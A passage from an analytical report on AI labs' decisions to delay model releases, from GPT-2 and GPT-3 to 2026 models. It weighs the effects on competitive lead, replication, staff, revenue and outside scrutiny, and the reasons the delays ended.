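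OpenAI also learned from the smaller models what people would use GPT-2 for, which a developer can't learn if it lets nobody use a model. By November people were using them to help correct grammar, complete code and write poetry, and OpenAI said this variety made it more confident about releasing the larger versions.

Solaiman and colleagues foresaw the main way that misuse later spread. They wrote that because convincing text was hard to produce in bulk, somebody would eventually build an easy public interface that unskilled people could abuse, but that it was hard to predict when. Five years later Clark, a co-author, wrote that abuse had spread only after companies built such interfaces. The delay had helped OpenAI identify the danger, but it informed a decision about publishing weights.

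OpenAI also learned a good deal about GPT-4 and Sora from expert testers, but Bing's behaviour in long conversations became widely known only after Microsoft opened it to the public.

### A longer lead

The best evidence that delay can lengthen a lead comes from GPT-3. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he does not estimate by how much.

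Cottier reasons that rivals had not yet grasped how much they could gain just by making language models larger. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the Gopher team had already begun to scale up its models but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether inside information, the paper or later publicity had the most effect. Public interest rose sharply only when people began posting what they had made with GPT-3.

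This suggests that a delay protects a lead best when nobody knows about the model. Most developers in the table announced their models, and rivals often caught up before the public had access. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 47 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models.

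GPT-4 kept its lead much longer, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute offer a simpler explanation than OpenAI's near-silence before release. OpenAI used about 26 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as Meta used for Llama 2, its largest open model of July 2023. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher than the original GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the training compute. Open developers at first lacked the chips to match GPT-4 and later needed far fewer of them, and neither fact depended much on whether OpenAI released GPT-4 in August 2022 or March 2023.

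Keeping the methods secret also holds back volunteers and universities more than the rivals a leading company worries about. In *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022), Cottier estimates that publishing GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI two months but Meta only two weeks. Knowing all of a model's training settings would save someone copying it about 8 per cent of the computing cost.

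Withholding a model can even prompt others to release open ones sooner. Meta wrote in its OPT-175B paper that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to study large language models. BigScience, an international research project, said it was releasing BLOOM so that full access to such models would not be limited to a few industrial labs. OPT-175B and BLOOM are stronger evidence for Clark's suspicion of a backlash than the copies of GPT-2, because both groups spent large sums and gave their reasons. Cottier does not think these models sped up the leading companies, which had moved ahead by then.

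### What the delays cost

Google is the clearest case of a lab losing staff over a delay. De Freitas and Shazeer left because it refused to release their chatbot. Researchers generally want others to see and check their work, and Cottier thinks this is one reason companies published so many technical details. Waiting also puts pressure on the people who stay. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying the GPT-3 paper was nerve-racking, because a competitor might publish first. Yet the same person doubted that the delay had achieved much, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count".

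The lost revenue is harder to establish, since only Anthropic's chief executive has made a strong claim about it and nobody can test that claim. The cost must depend heavily on what else the company has to sell. Anthropic had no other product when it held back Claude in 2022. In 2026 it could sell Opus while restricting Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra while it reworked GPT-6.1. Google's delay may have saved it money in the short run, because its chatbot might have reduced its income from search. As companies add products, withholding one model for a few months costs them less, which may partly explain why they did it more openly in 2026.

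The delays limited outside scrutiny, some more than others. Outsiders could study the smaller versions of GPT-2 throughout the delay and replicate the full one, and more than 50 experts tried GPT-4 before release. But outsiders had almost no access to LaMDA for over a year, and they could not check the mathematics score OpenAI reported for o3. An API allows some outside study without releasing the weights. Cottier argues that API access is enough for many researchers who want to study how a model behaves, though they need the weights to examine how it works inside or to retrain it freely. When a lab keeps a model fully internal, outsiders have neither API access nor the weights.

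### Why the delays ended

Competition ended the delays for LaMDA and the first Claude. Google had refused for years to release anything like ChatGPT, but it announced Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic said it was releasing Claude because the gap with public models had narrowed. Neither company claimed it had reached a safety standard set in advance. Competition may also have hurried the releases of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's o3, but other causes explain their timing at least as well.

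Replication did not end any delay by itself. By November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" could no longer work for GPT-2, because determined people could reproduce it from what OpenAI had already published. One of the Brown students reckoned that a high school student with enough money could make a copy using Nvidia's training code, released that September. The copies removed the best reason for waiting, but OpenAI still kept to its own schedule. They would have mattered more if OpenAI had wanted to withhold GPT-2 permanently.

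When OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Fable 5, each company said its safeguards were ready, but each was judging its own work. The US government was the only outside body to overrule a developer, temporarily forcing Fable 5 off the market after its release.

OpenAI released Sora and o3 once it had versions it could afford to run for customers. It was still changing both models for most of the delay, so it had little to release sooner. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to these two because a successor replaced it, although OpenAI had shelved it because of its behaviour, not its cost.

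A developer's reason for starting a delay is a poor guide to when it will end. Google held LaMDA back over safety concerns, but released Bard because of a rival. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse and released it after finding little. Of these cases, GPT-2 comes closest to a developer describing a test in advance and then applying it, but OpenAI had not said how much misuse would have changed its mind.

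### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few for statistics, and six of them come from OpenAI. They also differ in almost everything that might affect the outcome, including the type of model, the number of competitors and the cost of training. GPT-6.1 Astra came seven years after GPT-2, and by then a student with borrowed computing time could no longer hope to copy the leading model.

Motives are mixed, and people inside the same company may honestly describe them differently because they dealt with different colleagues. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason" for not releasing LaMDA and similar models, and that her managers were genuinely worried. Jeff Dean spoke to Google's staff about reputation, and other employees thought executives feared for the search business.

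We can only estimate what would have happened if the labs had released these models earlier. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 are the most careful. He estimates that it sped up DeepMind and Google by between one month and a year and a half, a range wider than most of the delays in the table.

The record also omits undisclosed delays. Cottier writes that at least two developers at leading labs told him that companies sometimes keep models secret for a while, but he has no record of those conversations. The GPT-3 delay is known mainly from interviews and his estimates of the dates. If secrecy protects a lead better than an announced delay, the missing cases may well include those where withholding helped the developer most.
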